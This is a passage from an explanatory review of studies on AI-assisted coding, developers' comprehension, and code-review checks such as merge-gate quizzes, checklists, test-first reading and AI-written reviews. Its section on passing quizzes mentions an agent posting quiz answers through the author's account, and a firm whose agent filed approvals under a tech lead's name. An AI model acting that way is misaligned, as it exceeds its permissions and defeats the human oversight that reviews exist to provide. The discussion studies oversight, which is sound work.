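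### Accepting edits and asking questions

In the web game experiment, agent users could accept edits one file at a time, accept them all with a click, or type the next request, which accepted the pending edits automatically. The seven students who accepted files individually averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, the 20 who clicked to accept everything averaged 66%, and the six who ever accepted edits by typing the next request averaged 62%. These groups overlap because some students used more than one method.

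This is a correlation, and the groups are tiny. Students who accepted edits automatically had also scored lower on the web programming quiz beforehand (60%, compared with 71% for those who accepted edits file by file). Automatic acceptance was still associated with lower comprehension after Balepur and colleagues controlled for quiz scores. But conscientious students may both check each file and try harder on the questions, in which case making everyone click once per file would do little to improve comprehension.

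Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people using the AI assistant and found a similar pattern. Four people who had the assistant write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who had it write the code and then asked it questions to check their understanding averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Four who repeatedly asked the assistant to find or fix their errors had the lowest average, 24%.

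Participants chose these habits themselves, and two people are far too few to show that asking questions after generating code works. Those two people's scores show that a person can let an AI system write the code and still do well on a test taken without it.

### Extending the code afterwards

Researchers can also test understanding by asking people to modify the code. Balepur and colleagues gave their students 20 more minutes to add coloured symbols, a reset button and a new way to win. Everyone used the chatbot this time, so those who had used the agent had to work on their code by hand.

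Agent users met slightly more of the requirements, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for students' earlier quiz scores, but the true difference could be anywhere from 16 points in the chatbot users' favour to 24 in the agent users' favour. Measuring only how well students modified the code would suggest that the agent did no harm.

Balepur and colleagues argue that two effects cancelled out. Agent users started with a more complete game, which makes it easier to add features, but understood it less well. Their statistical model splits the 4 points as follows:

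+18 (better starting game) − 20 (lower comprehension) + 6 (everything else) ≈ +4

Agent users have an advantage in the raw results, but they are about 14 points behind once the model controls for initial success.

The reversal depends on comparing students whose games were equally good, which may not be fair. Nearly all agent users produced a good game, whatever their ability, while among chatbot users the better programmers tended to do so. The comparison is therefore between ordinary agent users and stronger than average chatbot users. The researchers adjusted for ability, but measured it only with a 12-question quiz. Students who tried harder may also have understood more and added more features. The cancelling effects are a reasonable explanation, but the experiment randomly assigned only the tool, not the quality of the first game or students' understanding of it.

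Performance on a task like this depends on how comprehensible the code is as well as on what its owner understood. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested comprehensibility more directly by giving the code to new developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes, some with AI and some without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 75 other developers, mostly professionals, to each extend one of those solutions without AI.

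Developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend code written without AI. The difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range for the effect of AI assistance runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code could still be moderately harder to extend. The extended code was about the same in both groups in quality, as scored by an automatic tool, and in test coverage.

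Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. The results leave out the rest, so the times would not show whether people gave up more often on confusing code. The code dates from late 2024, when the developers mostly used Copilot and ChatGPT, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

Subject to those limits, Borg and colleagues found no sign that AI assistance made code much harder to work on for developers who hadn't written it. This suggests that the lower scores in the other experiments are due less to the code than to how the developers produced it, since accepting an agent's edits takes fewer decisions than writing a program by hand.

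### How the measure changes the verdict

| Study | Participants | Tools compared | Competency tested | Code visible? | Result with more AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balepur and colleagues, recall | 54 students | Editing agent, chatbot | Recall | No | Much worse at recognising snippets, somewhat worse on names |
| Same, purpose | Same | Same | Summarising | Relevant snippet | Worse |
| Same, alteration | Same | Same | Tracing | Relevant snippet | No clear difference |
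| Same, extension | Same | Same | Modifying own code | Yes | No clear difference |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 students, researchers and professionals | Any AI tools, none | Locating and explaining own code | Yes | Slightly worse |
| Qiao and Haque | 18 graduate students | Copilot, none | Tracing, summarising and locating bugs in existing code | Not specified | No clear difference |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 Python programmers | Chat assistant, none | Debugging, reading and concepts | Quiz examples, not own code | Worse, mostly at debugging |
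| Borg and colleagues | 75 developers, mostly professional | AI-assisted code, unassisted code | Modifying someone else's code | Yes | No clear difference |

None of these experiments found that people who had more help from AI clearly understood the code better. Their other results depend heavily on what the researchers measured. The same 27 or so agent users did very poorly at recognising snippets of their code, were no worse than anyone else at predicting the effect of a change, and finished more of the game than the students who wrote the code themselves.

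Hiding the code probably widens the gap too. The largest gap, 37 percentage points, came from a task that people could have done perfectly by looking at their files. With the files open, Martin-Lopez and colleagues found a gap of about 6 points. The two experiments also had different participants, tools and questions, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference came from hiding the code. An experimenter could measure that effect by asking the same questions twice, first with the code hidden and then with it open.

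The recall scores are relevant to whether developers could discuss their code in a meeting without opening it. The extension task is a better guide to whether they could fix the code with the files in front of them, although 20 minutes on a small game is weak evidence of how well they could maintain a large system.

### Whether forgetting the text matters

A natural objection is that people have no reason to remember the wording of code they never typed. Independent reviewers haven't typed the changes they check either, and nobody expects them to recognise the exact text a week later. Forgetting whether the agent wrote `total >= 50` or `not total < 50` makes no difference to the shop, because both conditions give the same result for every order. On this view, the chatbot users' 96% is only evidence that people remember what they have written.

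The objection is right about the snippet questions but weaker against the questions about names, because knowing which functions exist helps a person decide where to look. The experienced reviewers described earlier relied heavily on such knowledge of their systems. Developers who accept agents' code for months without learning what is in it may have less of this knowledge for the next review. These experiments were too short to test this, since each covered only a session or two of programming.

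The main reply to the objection is that reasoning scores also fell. Agent users were worse at stating the purpose of a snippet they could see, and Martin-Lopez's participants gave fewer correct answers even with all their code open. Poor memory for text can't easily explain either result. These deficits matter because someone who misunderstands what a function is for may check it against the wrong requirement.

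However, the reply only partly succeeds. The alteration questions also required reasoning, and agent users did about as well on them as chatbot users. These questions are arguably the closest of the four types to careful review, since working out that a message would never update is much like working out what `last_n` returns when `n` is 0. The purpose questions partly tested general knowledge of web programming, and the drop with the code open was small. Together, the experiments make it likely that people understand code less well when AI writes it for them, but they leave open whether people are much worse at checking it.

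To settle that, researchers would have to ask people whether their code is correct, and none of these experiments reports how well participants could judge this. Balepur and colleagues did collect relevant data. They asked students who had submitted their games to tick the requirements they had met, and separately scored each game against a detailed list. Comparing the students' answers with the scores would show how often students believed that a faulty feature worked, and whether agent users made this mistake more often. The comparison would be rough because agent users' games had fewer faults to miss, but it would directly measure how well students judged correctness.

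## Whether making reviewers show their understanding improves review

Researchers have questioned developers about their own code to find out what they understood. A company could ask reviewers similar questions and require correct answers before they can approve a change. Reviewers who expect a quiz may read more of the change, in which case the quiz would improve oversight as well as measure it, but they may also read only enough to pass.

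A search of work published up to early December 2026 found no trial that compared how many faults reviewers missed when they did and didn't have to predict output, explain a change or pass a quiz. Rahman and colleagues still list which evidence improves the review of AI-written changes as a question for future research. Researchers have run trials of checklists, reading the tests first and AI-written reviews, but the evidence on quizzes comes mostly from teaching.

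### Questions about students' own programs

Teachers have long known that a student can hand in a working program without being able to explain how it works. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners’ Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, studied 291 engineering students in their second programming course. Each student wrote a program to average rainfall figures, ignoring invalid entries. Software then generated two or three multiple-choice questions from each student's program, and students could answer only once.

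The questions were deliberately simple, but 79 students (27%) got at least one wrong. The success rate was 86% for picking out the names of variables, 85% for identifying a line that could trigger the program's error-handling code, and 96% for stating the purpose of a line. Students who got the error-handling or purpose question wrong tended to earn fewer points on the course, while those who misidentified their variables did about as well as everyone else. The students took the course in early 2021, before AI coding tools were common, so people could misunderstand their own working programs even without using AI.

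Caniço and Santos (2026), in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners’ Code*, tried such questions as an exam. Eighteen beginners had 30 minutes to answer 15 questions about programs they had submitted earlier in the course. Their scores correlated at 0.78 with their scores on a handwritten programming test, though with so few students the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

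Only one of the 18 was wrong about what a function would return, but 11 were wrong about how many times it would assign a value to a variable. One student's program counted the divisors of a number, and anyone who remembers that can say it returns 2 for the number 7 without following the loop.

Questions about people's own code can therefore identify weaker programmers. Neither experiment tested whether answering the questions improved students' understanding, or whether students who answered correctly would have caught more faults.

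### Predicting output before running the code

To use prediction as a check, a reviewer chooses an input, writes down the result they expect, runs the code and compares the actual result with the prediction. This requires the reviewer to trace the code, unless they predict the result from the function's name or purpose.

Predicting what a function returns from its name, without tracing the code, can be useful in a review. A reviewer who trusts the name `last_n` will predict an empty list when `n` is 0, and will be surprised when the function returns every order. A teacher would mark that prediction wrong, but it exposed the fault. A reviewer who traces the code correctly will predict every order, see that the prediction matches, and perhaps move on. It would be better to have reviewers write down what the code should return, so that they also have to judge whether it is correct.

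Each prediction takes a few minutes, and the reviewer has to get the changed program running. A reviewer can pass without checking anything by choosing an easy input such as 2, or by running the code first and copying the answer. If the company chose the inputs instead, someone else would have to think of trying 0, which is the hardest part of the review.

### Explaining the change

Reviewers practise summarising when they explain a change in their own words. A reviewer of the online shop's change might write, "Orders that come to £50 or more before vouchers now get free delivery." A manager who read this would see at once that the code uses the wrong total.

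Having reviewers explain a change in writing depends on a second person reading the explanations, so it takes two people's time. Reviewers can reword the agent's description without understanding the change if nobody reads what they write. If an AI system marks the explanations, the company is relying on that system to understand the change. The closest thing to a trial of this method is Dunsmore's inspection experiment, in which readers who wrote specifications did not find significantly more defects.

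Companies can also ask the person who requested the change to review and explain it first. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers rated review by the author (41%) or by an AI tool (69%) before a human reviewer sees the change as the most helpful strategies. One participant's rule for authors was "you must carefully review your own code before you're asking my time". These ratings reflect how helpful the steps felt to developers, and a step can save reviewers effort without helping them catch faults.

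### Reading a summary instead of writing one

When an agent writes the description, the reviewer no longer has to work out a summary. *A Tale of Two Comprehensions?* (Karas, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 27 programmers as they either wrote summaries of code or read existing summaries and rated their quality. The programmers read code in similar ways in both tasks but differed somewhat in where they focused their attention. Experience also affected these patterns.

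Giving people a summary therefore seems to change what they look at. The eye movements don't show that the people who wrote summaries understood the code better. Those who read a summary also had to rate it, which gave them a reason to compare it with the code. A reviewer with a plausible description and 30 files to read may not make that comparison.

*How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests, and finished with them sooner, when the descriptions were more structured. Simple changes may be both easier to describe clearly and quicker to review, so the description may not have caused the difference.

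*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found serious mismatches between description and code in 1.7% of agents' pull requests, including descriptions of edits that the agent never made. Those pull requests took 3.5 times as long to merge. The paper suggests that reviewers check that the change isn't empty, compare the length of the description with the amount of code, and look for leftover template phrases. These checks take seconds and catch crude errors, but they would not catch a fluent but false description of `last_n` as returning the newest order first.

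### Quizzes before merging

Several developers have built tools that add a quiz before a change is merged into the shared code. When a reviewer approves a pull request, *PR Quiz*, by the developer dkamm, has a language model write multiple-choice questions about it. By default, the reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts. According to the launch post, *Show HN* (2025), the tool blocks merging until the reviewer passes. The post also reports that, in limited testing, models that reason at length before answering wrote better questions.

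*I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* (IslandBytes) describes a tool that questions the author of a change instead of the reviewer. Claude writes three questions, and the author must answer all of them correctly before merging, with no limit on attempts. Generating the questions typically costs five to ten US cents per pull request, but the developer's time costs far more. At five minutes a quiz, a team that merges 100 changes a week would spend more than eight hours a week answering questions.

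A quiz usually can't test whether a reviewer recognises faulty code, which is the most important competency, though it can cover any other. The model takes its answers from the submitted code, so it treats the code as correct. For example, a quiz might ask whether delivery is free on a £52 order with a £5 voucher. The shop's code ignores vouchers, so the answer key has "yes". A reviewer who knows the managers' rule will answer "no", because the customer pays only £47, and the tool will mark that wrong. The reviewer may then realise that the code is faulty, or may just change the answer to get through.

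Some questions also reveal the problem that the reviewer is supposed to find. In a sample question from sphinx-ci, a similar tool, the reviewer is told that a change adds a way into the system without checking who is using it, and is asked what the risk is. This helps a reviewer who missed the problem, but because the model found it, a correct answer doesn't show that the reviewer would have found it alone.

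Models can write accurate questions, at least simple ones. *VibeJam* (2026), which presents a platform for studying how people build websites with agents, reports that a hand check of 27 generated questions found no factual errors. The questions only asked which features and functions a website contained. Balepur and colleagues also tested whether people could guess the answers to generated recall questions from the wording of the options. Two students who had not seen the code scored 38%, below the 50% expected by chance.

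The time allowed for a quiz affects what it measures. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) gave participants only two to three minutes to answer four comprehension questions with the code still on screen, so that they could not put off reading it until the quiz. A reviewer with ten minutes can approve first, then search the change for the three or four facts the questions mention. The quiz would then add a little reading, but none of the open-ended search that finds unexpected faults.

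### Passing the quiz without understanding the code

Three questions with four options each have 64 possible sets of answers. An author with unlimited attempts will eventually guess the right set, and four attempts are always enough if the tool shows which answers were wrong. With a limit of three attempts, the chance of passing by guessing is about 5% without that feedback and 42% with it.

The tool that IslandBytes describes stores the answers in a hidden comment in the pull request. Anyone can reverse the encoding in seconds and read the answers instead of guessing. A developer could fix this by storing the answers elsewhere.

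Stopping an AI system from answering is harder. The IslandBytes tool accepts answers only from the author's account, but the author can paste the questions into a chatbot, and an agent with access to the account could post the answers itself. The firm whose agent filed approvals under a tech lead's name had the same problem. Caniço and Santos avoided it by bringing their students into a room and forbidding AI, which no company could do for every approval. A colleague could question reviewers in person about a random sample of the changes they approved, though this would take some of the colleague's time.

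Honest reviewers who answer the model's questions every day will also learn which details usually come up, and they may start to read for those details. Their scores would then rise even if they caught no more faults.

The rules about which changes need a quiz may also affect how developers work. PR Quiz skips changes of fewer than 100 lines by default, which would exempt the shop's £50 edit and most changes in Google's study of code review. Developers who dislike quizzes could split their work into smaller changes to stay under the limit. Splitting the work might improve review more than the quiz does, if each part makes sense on its own.

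### Checklists

A checklist lists what reviewers should look for, such as whether a loop stops at the right point. Depending on its items, it can require them to trace the code or judge whether it is correct. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022), in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, tested two versions of a checklist with 67 professional developers in India. The developers reviewed three changes to a text editor, the same changes Baum and colleagues had used in their experiment on working memory.

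One group had no guidance, and another had a list of 18 items beside the code. A third had a guided version of the list, which took them through the change one class and method at a time, highlighted the relevant code and required them to tick each item before moving on. The researchers made sure that each defect had at least one relevant item on the list.

| | No guidance (29 people) | Checklist (23) | Guided checklist (15) |
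|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, small change (31 lines, 3 defects) | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Defects found, large change (490 lines, 9 defects) | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Defects found, large change (233 lines, 10 defects) | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Median time for all three reviews | 42 minutes | 46 minutes | 53 minutes |

The guided checklist did best on the small change, and the ordinary checklist did best on one of the large ones, but the evidence for both results is weak. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues made many comparisons, few of which were significant even by a lenient standard, and they reported finding no strong relationship between guidance and performance.

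All three groups did so badly that a real benefit would have been hard to detect. Most participants did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. Most of one group in Baum's experiment had caught the swapped positions in the small change, so more experienced reviewers might have made better use of the list.

A company that accepts reviews only from people who pass a quiz could miss real defects. Participants in the trial answered comprehension questions after each change, and those who spent longer reviewing tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.46). But when the researchers left out everyone who had answered none of the questions about a change correctly, they were surprised to find that this removed several people who had found real defects.

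Reviewers can tick every box on a checklist without reading the code, and the guided version would only make them tick boxes more often. Long lists can also hinder reviewers who take them seriously. *Less is More* (2022), a paper on checklists for security reviews, warns that items irrelevant to a change may make reviewers perform worse.

### Reading the tests first

Tests show what a program should do with particular inputs, so reading them first can help a reviewer form an idea of the change's purpose before seeing how the code achieves it. In interviews and a survey for *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019), developers gave this as the main advantage of reading tests first.

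The same researchers ran an experiment in which 92 people, mostly experienced developers, reviewed one or two changes to a small game. The review tool showed some of them the tests first and others the production code (the code that users run) first. They could switch between the two at any time.

| Share found | Tests first | Production code first |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs in production code | 28% | 33% |
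| Maintainability problems in production code | 8% | 21% |
| Bugs in tests | 40% | 17% |
| Maintainability problems in tests | 18% | 13% |

Reviewers who saw the tests first found more than twice the share of bugs in the tests that other reviewers found, but less than half the share of maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in the production code. The other two differences could easily be chance, as could the difference in average time (about seven minutes against six and a half). Seeing the tests first shifted reviewers' attention but didn't make them better at finding bugs in the production code.

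Most reviewers don't start with the tests. Of 103 developers whom Spadini and colleagues surveyed, 18% always or almost always did, and 40% never or almost never did. *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that only 26% of reviewers made their first comment on a test file, and that adopting automated checks did not change this. Some developers in Spadini's survey wanted to understand the code and decide for themselves what needed testing before they saw the author's tests. Others said the tests they received were too poor to learn from.

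The first objection is stronger for AI-written changes because the tests may share the code's errors, as *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns. A reviewer who starts with a test that ignores vouchers may assume they don't matter before reading the code. But finding more of the bugs in tests is more useful when a team relies on those tests to judge later changes. A company can set its review tool to show tests first with almost no effort, though a reviewer can still scroll past them.

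### How AI-written reviews steer people

An AI-written review does more of the reviewer's work than a description does, because it identifies lines that may be wrong. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how such reviews affected 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of programs 75 to 528 lines long. The researchers had planted 48 problems in the programs, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors.

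Developers reviewed some programs unaided. For others, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which used GPT-4 at the time. For a third set, they received a review presented as AI-generated, which the researchers had written to include every planted problem.

ChatGPT's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. If the developers with ChatGPT's reviews had kept its findings and searched for the rest as successfully as unaided developers, they would have found about 71% (42% plus half of the remaining 58%). The comparison is rough, since the problems ChatGPT missed may also have been harder for people to see.

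The location of the comments suggests that developers given ChatGPT's reviews searched less widely than unaided developers. They commented on 371 different lines in all, compared with 484, although they reported more problems per review (11.8 against 7.7). Many of the extra problems were minor. ChatGPT missed, for example, a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's findings on average. Those who received the complete review kept nearly all of its findings, so they caught almost everything. They saved no time, because they still had to check each comment, and they were no more confident. Today's models find far more than GPT-4 did, so a good result is more likely, but it is harder to tell what the person contributed.

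Tufano and colleagues' experiment was too small to settle whether ChatGPT's review helps developers report planted problems. The estimates are compatible with the review either halving or doubling a developer's odds of reporting a given problem. The evidence for a change in where people looked is stronger.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the person has submitted their own comments. The reviewer would then still search for problems independently, and a company could compare the two sets of findings. Developers may not welcome the delay. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a tool that presented its review at the start to one that waited for questions, though this depended on how well they knew the code.

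*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes another kind of help, an AI agent that answers reviewers' questions about an AI-written change and points to the lines that support each answer, so that reviewers could check the answers. However, reviewers could also use the agent to answer a quiz about the change without understanding it themselves.

### Time for checks or time for specifications

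The best argument for comprehension checks is that reviewers can currently approve a change without any effort. A reviewer who has to write two sentences about a change must at least open it. Those sentences also leave a record. If a shop later gives customers with vouchers free delivery by mistake, it can check whether the reviewer misunderstood the code or understood it but didn't know the shop's delivery rule. *Examen*, a quiz tool that people run on their own projects, also records how confident they were in each answer, which could help identify reviewers who are confident but wrong.

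Checks may also make it clearer who is responsible for a change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29% of practitioners said that unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 15% for a human-written one. Requiring a named person to explain the change would give reviewers someone to ask, though that person might not know the answer.

However, the time spent on quizzes might be better spent elsewhere. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Respondents were somewhat more likely to compare an agent's output with the requirements (63%) than to inspect the changed lines (56%). In the eight hours a week that a team might spend on quizzes, it could write many tests, which a computer can rerun on every later change.

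Tests are most valuable when they contain information that the code doesn't. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with small Python functions, each containing one planted bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values, and nothing in the code mentioned the convention it broke. In all five attempts, an AI reviewer questioned an assumption about sorting but declared the function correct. Its detection rate on the other functions ranged up to 100%. The experiments compared AI review with executable scenarios, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run. The researchers wrote each scenario to expose a known bug, so the comparison doesn't show that a team would think of the right scenarios.

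A proof goes further than a test because it covers every input. For `last_n`, a developer could specify that the result must contain `n` items, or the whole list if it has fewer than `n`. With four orders and an `n` of 0, the specification requires an empty result but the function returns all four, so a proof would fail and expose the fault. After a fix, the proof could succeed while customers still saw their oldest order first, because the specification doesn't cover how the items are sorted. A person still has to understand the specification, which may be much shorter than the code, and judge whether it matches what the managers wanted.

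A reviewer could combine the two approaches by writing a few examples of the required behaviour before looking at the agent's code or tests. Writing "A £52 order with a £5 voucher pays for delivery" takes a minute and requires the reviewer to judge correctness. An AI system could suggest examples too, but only someone who knows the managers' rule can confirm them. Examples wouldn't help with an edit that nobody requested, such as a new way of rounding prices, so somebody would still need to read the change.
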